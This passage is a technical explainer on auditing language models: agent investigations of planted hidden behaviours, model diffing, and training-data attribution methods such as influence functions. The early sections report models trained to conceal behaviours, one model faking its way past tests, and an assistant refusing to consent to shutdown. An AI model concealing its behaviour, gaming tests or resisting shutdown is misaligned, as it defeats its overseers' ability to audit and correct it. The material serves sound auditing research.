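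The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. A second round of training taught the models not to disclose the behaviour. The milder version used only examples of concealment, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised examples of disclosure.

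The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test, either with no other tools or with one of 12 extra tools. The researchers ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on every model. At the end of each run, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent | Access needed | Success rate |
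|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Queries | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | Queries | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | Queries | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | Queries | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | Queries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | Weights | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its answer. "Scaffolded" means another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together. Without scaffolding, the three techniques did no better than chat alone.

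User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Chat alone rarely exposed the bias, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. With user sampling, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

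Tools that needed access to the weights helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, raising the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one such model, which opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two query-only tools. On models with the stronger concealment training, the weight-based tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average.

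Honesty steering, which shifts activations in a direction associated with honest answers, reduced success overall. Steered models often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of problem the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence without making the investigator more successful. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In other runs, the agent misread the evidence it had. For example, one model wrote code that faked its way past tests. The autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Agents with Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. A more capable investigator might narrow this gap.

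How the model learned the behaviour affected agents' success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with mild concealment training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On these conversation-trained models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of chat alone.

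An outside auditor may also be unable to use the best techniques in the table. Sampling a user's message requires control over the format of the raw prompt, but Sheshadri and colleagues say most commercial interfaces offer something similar to their chat-only setting. The advantage of query-only tools could shrink as models change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports shifting from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks to immediate safety work. One reason is that newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less in the output for an auditor to read.

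### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can limit the search to what fine-tuning changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested two ways of doing this on AuditBench.

The first works on the weights. The auditor subtracts each old weight matrix from the new one and uses singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

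W(new) − W(old) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method keeps only the first and largest term, on the theory that a planted behaviour is concentrated there while smaller changes are spread over the other terms. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models trained on conversations.

The second method, adversarial decoding, compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token and amplifies the differences. The resulting text can include words that fine-tuning made slightly more likely but that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce in normal conversation. The method performed as well as the first, and it needs token scores but not weights. It also worked when the researchers replaced the earlier model with a reference that had a safety prompt.

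*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer can easily make such comparisons with its own checkpoints. They are most useful when a company suspects a particular round of fine-tuning, and less useful for detecting a tendency that both versions share.

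### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The hidden behaviours in AuditBench came from brief training that targeted them directly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activity, so the behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually from varied data.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another language model then picked out strange responses and investigated them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that called a function with the parameters "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the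 parameters "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in one of 30.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to an interpretability tool: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

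Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to audit than natural ones because they introduce something out of place. If a model has learned to conceal a word, its activations may contain that word even though the conversation does not, so an auditor can look for content that does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour, such as the parameter names, is often already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

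This is strong evidence against assuming that success in auditing games will carry over, but the test covered a particular task. The predictor was told which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor often has to discover that a behaviour exists. The test also excluded steering and other interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Anyone able to query the model could have tried the edit instead of predicting its result.

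A tool's success rate at recovering planted behaviours depends partly on how the test models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two public collections of models with planted behaviours and found that many training recipes had made the models worse at conversation. Scores on checks for this kind of damage predicted how well interpretability tools recovered the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that interpretability depends strongly on the training method.

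A data error also gave some AuditBench models an unplanned behaviour, in which they sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. In the stronger concealment training, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues had made the training data themselves and the fault was visible in plain text, but they discovered it only when they had a language model scan 11,060 completed investigations for anything other than the planted behaviours. The unplanned behaviour was present in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

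### How much a failed search proves

An auditor who suspects a specific behaviour can usually test the suspicion with prompts, so a positive finding does not have to rest on the tool that suggested it. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench. It uses a method that would find the behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the search finds nothing. The chance that the behaviour is there falls from 50% to about 30%:

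(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group of models, it falls only to about 44%.

Real searches also raise false alarms, which AuditBench's success rates do not count. The agent knew the model had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. When the agent could only chat with the model that opposed AI regulation, sixteen runs could produce up to 160 guesses, and only one run included the right answer. A classifier that had been given the answer identified the correct guess. An auditor of a commercial model would have to investigate each guess without knowing whether any was correct.

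A longer search helps only if the method can find the behaviour. AuditBench first confirmed that prompts could bring out every planted behaviour. Nobody can make that check for an unknown behaviour, and Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that no efficient search by queries can find.

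## Influence functions: estimating what one training example did

When an auditor finds an odd behaviour, the company that has to fix it will want to know which training data caused it. Retraining the model without a suspect document would show that document's effect, but it would take about eight weeks per document at the pace of the largest Olmo 3 model. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate what retraining would show. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

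### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss L(z) over n examples. Each example's loss is therefore multiplied by 1/n. Influence functions describe how the best weights change when the multiplier for one example z changes from 1/n to 1/n + ε. Setting ε to −1/n removes z from the training data.

Suppose first that the model has only one weight. At the best θ, the slope of the reweighted loss is zero:

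(average slope over all n examples) + ε ∇L(z) = 0

Raising ε by a small amount dε adds ∇L(z) dε to the left-hand side. To bring the total back to zero, θ has to move by some amount dθ. That move changes the average slope by H dθ, where H is the second derivative of the average loss, or its curvature. The two changes must cancel:

H dθ + ∇L(z) dε = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Let z′ be the query, meaning the output under investigation, such as a recited news story. When θ moves by dθ, the loss on z′ changes by about ∇L(z′) dθ. Removing z means a change in ε of −1/n, which cancels the minus sign, so the loss on z′ changes by about I/n, where

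I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If I is positive, removing z raises the loss on z′, so z helped the model produce z′. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to z.

The same formula applies to a model with many weights. Each gradient is then a list with one entry per weight, and H is a square table, called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of weights. The raised T means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results.

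Without H, the formula would only measure how similar two gradients are. H accounts for how much changing each weight would raise the loss on the rest of the data. If the average loss curves a hundred times more sharply along one weight than along another, the same gradient will move the first weight only a hundredth as far. Koh and Liang demonstrate the effect of H with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a new 7, but many of those images turned out to be harmful once H was included.

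### A worked example

Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient for an example z is θ − z, and H is 1.

For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing one example out of four means ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that the mean will change by 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual mean of the remaining examples, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

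For a query at 2, the loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and the gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, so I = 2 × 1 × (−6) = −12. The predicted change in loss is −12/4 = −3. The true change is −2, because the new mean fits the query perfectly. The formula correctly shows that the outlier was making the prediction worse, but it implies a loss of −1 after the removal, and a squared error cannot be negative.

The formula goes wrong because it replaces curves with straight lines. It keeps H at 1, although removing one of the four examples also removes a quarter of the curvature. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives the correct shift, −2. The formula also applies the query's initial rate of loss decrease, 2 per unit, to the whole shift, but the slope flattens to zero as θ approaches 2. The two errors partly offset each other here, since using the correct shift with the straight line would have given a change in loss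 of −4.

For a mean, the predicted shift is (n − 1)/n of the true one, which is 75% for four examples and 99.9999% for a million. The linear approximation is therefore a minor problem when an auditor asks about one web page among billions. It is a bigger problem for groups, because the formula estimates a group's influence by adding up its members' influences. For the 39 copies of the news agency story, that sum may be close to zero, even though removing all of them would probably stop the model from reciting the story.

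### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with p weights, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes roughly p³ operations. With eight billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries and about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. The formula also requires the gradient of every training example under consideration. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing these gradients for a whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining, and that a simple implementation would have to repeat this for each query.

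Koh and Liang needed only the product H⁻¹v, where v is the query's gradient, so they computed it without building H. They started with r = v and repeatedly replaced r with v + r − Hr. If H is 0.5 and v is 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the right answer of 2. In a neural network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Thousands of steps may be needed, and the whole process must be repeated for each new query. Later methods replace H with something simpler.

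*Gradient similarity* ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. This shortcut gave wrong estimates for the 7s, but it requires by far the least compute of these methods.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced *TRAK*, which compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This reduces billions of entries to k numbers, perhaps thousands, while approximately preserving how similar any two gradients are. TRAK then treats the network as if its output changed in proportion to changes in its weights. That reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula, and the curvature becomes a k × k table that a computer can invert. TRAK combines the results from a handful of separately trained models.

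Too much compression can make influential examples hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that reducing d dimensions to k can shrink a real influence to about k/d of its size, while the bound on scores for unrelated examples shrinks only to the square root of k/d of its size. If k is a hundredth of d, real influences could fall to a hundredth of their size while the bound falls only to a tenth.

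*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the structure of H. It treats each layer separately. For a single token, a layer's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs, and K-FAC assumes that these two quantities vary independently. It can then replace the layer's curvature table with one small table for the inputs and another for the outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 4.5 million billion entries, while the two K-FAC tables have 285 million in total.

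*EK-FAC* corrects some of the error from the independence assumption. It keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but measures the actual curvature along each one. This adds one number per weight, bringing the extra memory for a layer with M inputs and P outputs to M/P + P/M + 1 times the size of the layer, or 5.25 times for the layer above.

*LoGra* (2024) compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them, which avoids building the full gradient. Compressing each to 64 numbers would reduce the example's 67 million gradient entries to 4,096.

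Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced *TrackStar* in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), and describe its compression as equivalent to LoGra's. Before compressing the gradients, TrackStar scales down the entries for weights whose gradients are usually large. Afterwards, it applies a curvature table built partly from the training examples and partly from the queries, which reduces the effect of features that all the queries share, such as a common sentence template. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients do not rank highest for every query. As a result, a TrackStar score can rank documents but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

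In the table below, M and P are a layer's inputs and outputs, and k is the length of a compressed gradient.

| Method | What replaces H | Main memory cost | Passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Equal curvature in all directions | k numbers per example | One, to compute gradients |
| TRAK | A k × k table | k numbers per example for each trained model | One for each trained model |
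| LoGra | A table for the compressed gradients | k numbers per example | One, then a pass over the stored gradients |
| TrackStar | A table that also draws on the queries | k numbers per example | One, then a pass over the stored gradients |
| K-FAC | Two small tables per layer | M² + P² numbers per layer | One to fit the tables, then one per batch of queries |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's tables with corrected curvature | M² + P² + MP numbers per layer | Two to fit, then one per batch of queries |

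Storing compressed gradients is worthwhile when an auditor expects many queries, because new queries can be answered without another pass over the original data. The gradients still take up a lot of space. Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with eight billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. At 65,536 numbers per passage, the compressed gradients come to about 24 trillion numbers.

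K-FAC can also work with compressed gradients, but the choice of compression can affect the results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically (a correlation of at least 0.97) when both used the same compression. When they compressed the queries instead of the training gradients, the correlation with the other rankings fell to between 0.20 and 0.75. They had only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an auditor who reports an influence ranking should state both the compression method and the curvature method.

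Memory is now less of an obstacle than the number of training examples. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion weights using four H200 graphics chips. The calculation fits in memory for models of this size, but each run covered only 512 training sequences, so the runs didn't show that a full training set can be searched.

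### The first results on large language models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, a team based mainly at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights.

The researchers tried two ways to limit the number of training gradients they had to compute. First, they used keyword matching to select 10,000 candidate sequences for each query. This took little computation but would miss any influential text that shared few words with the query. Second, they compressed the queries' gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory together, then compared them all with each training sequence in a single pass. For most experiments, they used this second method to scan at least 10 million sequences, still a small part of the pretraining data. They also left out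 the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top-ranked sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the assistant's answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal wants its crew to stay. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that influence crossed languages more strongly in the larger models. When the researchers translated the query into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages remained influential.

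Influence was concentrated, but not in just a few sequences. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues also plotted scores for eight queries to the 52-billion-weight model, and no sequence had an influence above 1 on any of them. At an influence of 1, adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. They concluded that each of these answers drew on many training examples.

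The studies covered only the pretrained models, so they could not show why fine-tuning later made an assistant prefer one answer to another. Their results were also estimates from a formula whose assumptions do not hold for these models.

### What the formula measures in a neural network

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the average slope is zero. Developers usually stop earlier, to save money or because further training would make the model fit its training data too closely. If the slope is not zero, the derivation's first equation is false.

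The derivation also needs positive curvature in every direction. In large networks, the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse. In other directions the curvature can be negative, which would reverse the sign of the predicted shift. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the original formula as undefined in such cases.

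Finally, the formula assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model, but the result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining without the document could therefore produce many different models, and the differences between them may be larger than the effect of the document.

To deal with the curvature problem, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed in proportion to its weights. This curvature is never negative for the usual loss functions. They then add a positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so the formula uses (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹, where I here is the identity matrix. In the worked example, G is 1, so setting λ to 1 would halve the predicted shift from −1.5 to −0.75. The auditor has to choose λ, which Deng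 and colleagues point out is hard without a known right answer to compare against.

These changes make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared its output with the results of retraining and divided the discrepancy into five parts. The two approximation errors, from the straight-line assumption and inexact inversion, were small in the neural networks they tested. Most of the discrepancy came from the other three: the formula starts from the finished weights instead of new random ones, damping holds the weights near their current values, and retraining an unfinished model also trains it for longer.

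According to Bae and colleagues, the formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. This is the set of weights that minimises

(departure from the finished model's predictions on the training data) − L(z)/n + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

The PBRF therefore describes a small adjustment to the finished model that makes it worse at z, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving its weights far. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the formula's estimates correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99, and with retraining from scratch at −0.55 to 0.45.

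Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often good enough, for example when a developer wants to find mislabelled training examples. They consider it preferable in one respect, because it leaves out the effect of extra training, which has nothing to do with z. This is a reasonable defence of using influence functions to find suspicious data, but it does not help a developer who wants to say that its model would have behaved the same way without a particular book, since that is a claim about retraining. Grosse and colleagues add that the PBRF probably misses cases where an example helped the network form a new internal mechanism early in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice, and researchers have had to retrain models to find out how far the modified versions can be trusted.

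### Following the training run

Influence functions evaluate training examples only at the end of training, which causes a problem with text that the model has learned thoroughly. Deng and colleagues describe an objection that the formula ranks confidently predicted examples as unimportant. If a model can recite a document, the document's loss and gradient are close to zero, and so is its estimated influence, even if the model learned the text from that document.

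TracIn (2020) needs neither a minimum of the loss nor an inverse Hessian, because it estimates influence from the steps taken during training. When training takes a step on z with step size η, the weights change by −η∇L(z), and the loss on the query z′ falls by about η∇L(z′)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z, or over a set of saved checkpoints to reduce computation.

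However, TracIn ignores how later training changes the effect of each step. Suppose a model has one weight, the loss has curvature H, and a step on z moves the weight a little. Each later step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies that displacement by (1 − ηH). With η = 0.1 and H = 1, about 35% of the displacement remains after ten steps. If the curvature is negative, the displacement grows.

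SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025) account for these later steps. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly stable within each. MAGIC works backwards through the whole recorded run and calculates how the final loss on the query depends on the weight given to each example, which is close to the original question of what one example did. In a small test on GPT-2 by Liu and colleagues, MAGIC's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the effects of removing sequences and repeating the run.

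The answer applies only to one run, with its starting weights and data order, and takes a lot of computation to produce. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because neither scales well to large numbers of queries. Both methods also need records from training, so a company that might want to use them should ask its supplier, before training begins, to keep checkpoints and data-order logs.

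### Bayesian influence functions

Another way to avoid inverting H is to measure losses across many slightly different versions of the model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single set of trained weights with a random sample of nearby weights that also fit the data well. For each version, the method records the loss on the training example and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the model's behaviour on the query.

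The worked example shows why this gives similar information. At θ = 3.9, the loss on 10 is 18.605 and the loss on the query at 2 is 1.805. At θ = 4.1, they are 17.405 and 2.205. The first loss falls as the second rises, so the influence is negative, as before. For small variations in θ, the covariance of the two losses is about −12 times the variance of θ, which matches I = −12.

This method still works when some directions have no curvature, since it never divides by H. The computation goes into sampling instead, and whoever runs the method has to decide how far from the trained weights the samples may go. Kreer and colleagues report that it is currently limited to models of about three billion weights and 50 million tokens of data, far below the scale of a commercial language model.

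### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, June 2026) estimates the effects of whole groups of training examples and then identifies which examples in those groups were responsible. It does not use the gradients of the model's weights.

The software assigns each training example to several random groups. For each group, it trains a small adjustment to the model's activations that improves predictions on that group while leaving predictions on other data mostly unchanged. The model's weights stay fixed. To investigate a query, the auditor applies each adjustment in turn and records how much it lowers the loss on the query.

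Suppose there are four examples, A to D, and the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D} lower the loss by 5, 5 and 0 respectively. Many combinations of individual influences would fit these results; for example, B and C could each contribute 5 and D could contribute −5. The simplest explanation is that A contributes 5 and the others nothing. STRIDE chooses simple solutions like this one by penalising the total size of the influences, just as training a sparse autoencoder penalises the total activity of its features.

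The search therefore requires much less computation. In their largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 groups for about 11.4 million examples. For a model with 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one graphics chip, compared with an estimated 52.3 hours for LoGra, and used about half as much of the chip's memory. It also predicted the effects of real retraining better than the other methods they tested, although its correlation with those effects was only about 0.17.

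The paper describes STRIDE as grounded in retraining, but the method learns its adjustments from a frozen model, without using any retrained models. It therefore assumes that adjusting activations to favour a group has much the same effect as training on that group. It also assumes that the influences of individual examples add up, an assumption that would fail for the 39 copies of the news story, as it does for influence functions.

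The assumption that few examples matter is also questionable. The mathematical guarantee for recovering individual influences requires roughly 617 groups if about 50 of the 11.4 million examples influence a query. Dagli and colleagues report that a small fraction of the examples in their datasets held most of the influence. But in the 22-billion-weight model that Grosse and colleagues studied, even the top 1% of sequences often accounted for less than half of the positive influence. In a set of 11.4 million examples, the top 1% is 114,000. If influence is spread that widely, 1,000 groups are too few to identify the examples responsible. Because STRIDE favors explanations that involve few examples, an auditor could then blame a few documents for something the model learned from thousands.

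## Checking influence estimates by retraining

An influence estimate predicts how a model would have differed if some of its training data had been left out. Researchers can test the prediction by retraining the model without that data, which is called counterfactual retraining. They have mostly done this with small models. Their verdicts on the estimates' accuracy range from encouraging to very poor, largely because they disagree about what counts as a right answer.

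### Leaving out one example

In leave-one-out retraining, researchers train on the full dataset, train again without one example, and compare the two models. This follows the definition of influence exactly, but a single comparison reveals little because training runs also vary at random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a random draw from a range of possible models determined by the training data.

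Suppose the loss on a query varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain document raises the loss by 0.01 on average. If researchers average R runs with the document and R runs without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/R). To make the true effect twice as large as this error, they need R = 800, which means 1,600 training runs to test one document.

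Even then, averages can miss part of a data point's influence. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

Averaging over more runs does not help with repeated text, such as the 39 copies of the news agency story, because removing one copy has almost no effect. The same applies to a fact that dozens of documents state in different words. An estimate of zero means that the model did not need that document, though it may still have learned from it.

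### Random subsets and Shapley values

Removing a random half of the data gives the other copies a chance to be missing too. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. For each test photograph, they then fitted a formula to the results:

predicted output = c₀ + the sum of cᵢ over the training examples i in the subset

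The formula is called a datamodel, and the coefficient cᵢ estimates how much example i contributes to the output. The output was the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong label.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its training data include at least one of two copies of a document. Leave-one-out retraining gives each copy an influence of 0. If the model is instead retrained on random halves of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a coefficient of about 0.5. With 39 copies, random halves also fail, because the chance that the other 38 are all missing is about one in 275 billion. If each subset holds only 10% of the data, that chance is about 2%. The best subset size therefore depends on how often a text is repeated, which an auditor may not know.

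The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of models trained on new random subsets. The datamodels also predicted the effects of deliberate removals. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 chosen training photographs, or 0.4% of the total, was enough to make the classifier wrong.

Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight graphics chips could produce all 300,000 in about a week. At eight weeks per run, training the largest Olmo 3 model 300,000 times would take about 46,000 years. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole class of models that a training procedure can produce. But an auditor usually wants to know about the one model that a company deployed.

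Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. Imagine that the training examples join the dataset one at a time in random order. An example's Shapley value is the average change that it makes on joining:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(examples before i, plus i) − v(examples before i)]

Here v(S) is the output of a model trained on the set S. If 39 copies of a story are interchangeable, the first one added produces the whole change in output. Each copy comes first in 1/39 of the possible orders, so each gets 1/39 of the credit. The values always add up to the total effect of the data, which makes them attractive for paying rights holders. But they do not predict the effect of removing data, since a newspaper would earn its 1/39 for a page that the developer could delete without changing the output.

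Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the documents, which means about 550 billion models for just 39 documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, consider both Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining impractical for large language models.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned random subsets into a standard test for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers:

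1. draw many random subsets of the training data;
2. train one or more models on each subset and average their outputs on a query;
3. add up the method's influence estimates for the examples in each subset;
4. calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the real outputs, and average it over many queries.

A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the subsets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

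Random variation between runs lowers the score of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is usually close to the rank correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset. λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. For a typical query, λ was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model that they used as a text classifier. According to the formula, these are the highest scores that a perfect method could expect:

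| Runs per subset | Image classifier | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.45 would be close to the ceiling for the image classifier with one run per subset, but mediocre for GPT-2. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless researchers correct for noise. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate λ from only two runs per subset. Using that estimate, they reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

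*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence estimates from existing methods are also inconsistent when only the random seed or the order of the data changes.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues removed groups of sentences instead of single documents. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They then trained two models from the same starting weights, one on the full corpus and one on what was left. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

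The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. Each method ranked about five million sentences by how much more each one supported a correct sentence than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself".

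Their baseline was BM25, a formula that search engines use to match words. It never consults the model. For each query word, it adds

rarity of the word × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

where f is how often the word occurs in the document, and k and b are constants. With k = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word counts as 1, two count as 1.38 and ten as 1.96, so repeating a word brings diminishing returns.

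The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best influence method on the largest models.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
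| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

Not all of the low figures are failures. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC also ranked sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" highly, and these may well help a model learn that "boy" goes with "him". Most of the grammatical sentences that lacked the exact pattern were related to it in a similar way. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the methods find relevant text on average, but that this text often lacks the property itself.

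The results for facts are more troubling. In the Wikipedia experiment, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly. The researchers attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

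Facts were also hard to remove. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the corpus offered reasonable support. The filtered model failed on only 261 of those, although the researchers had deleted every sentence they found that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned one. Some of its remaining correct answers may be guesses, since a model can often pick the most common answer of the right kind. Deleting the documents that state a fact may therefore not stop a model from giving it.

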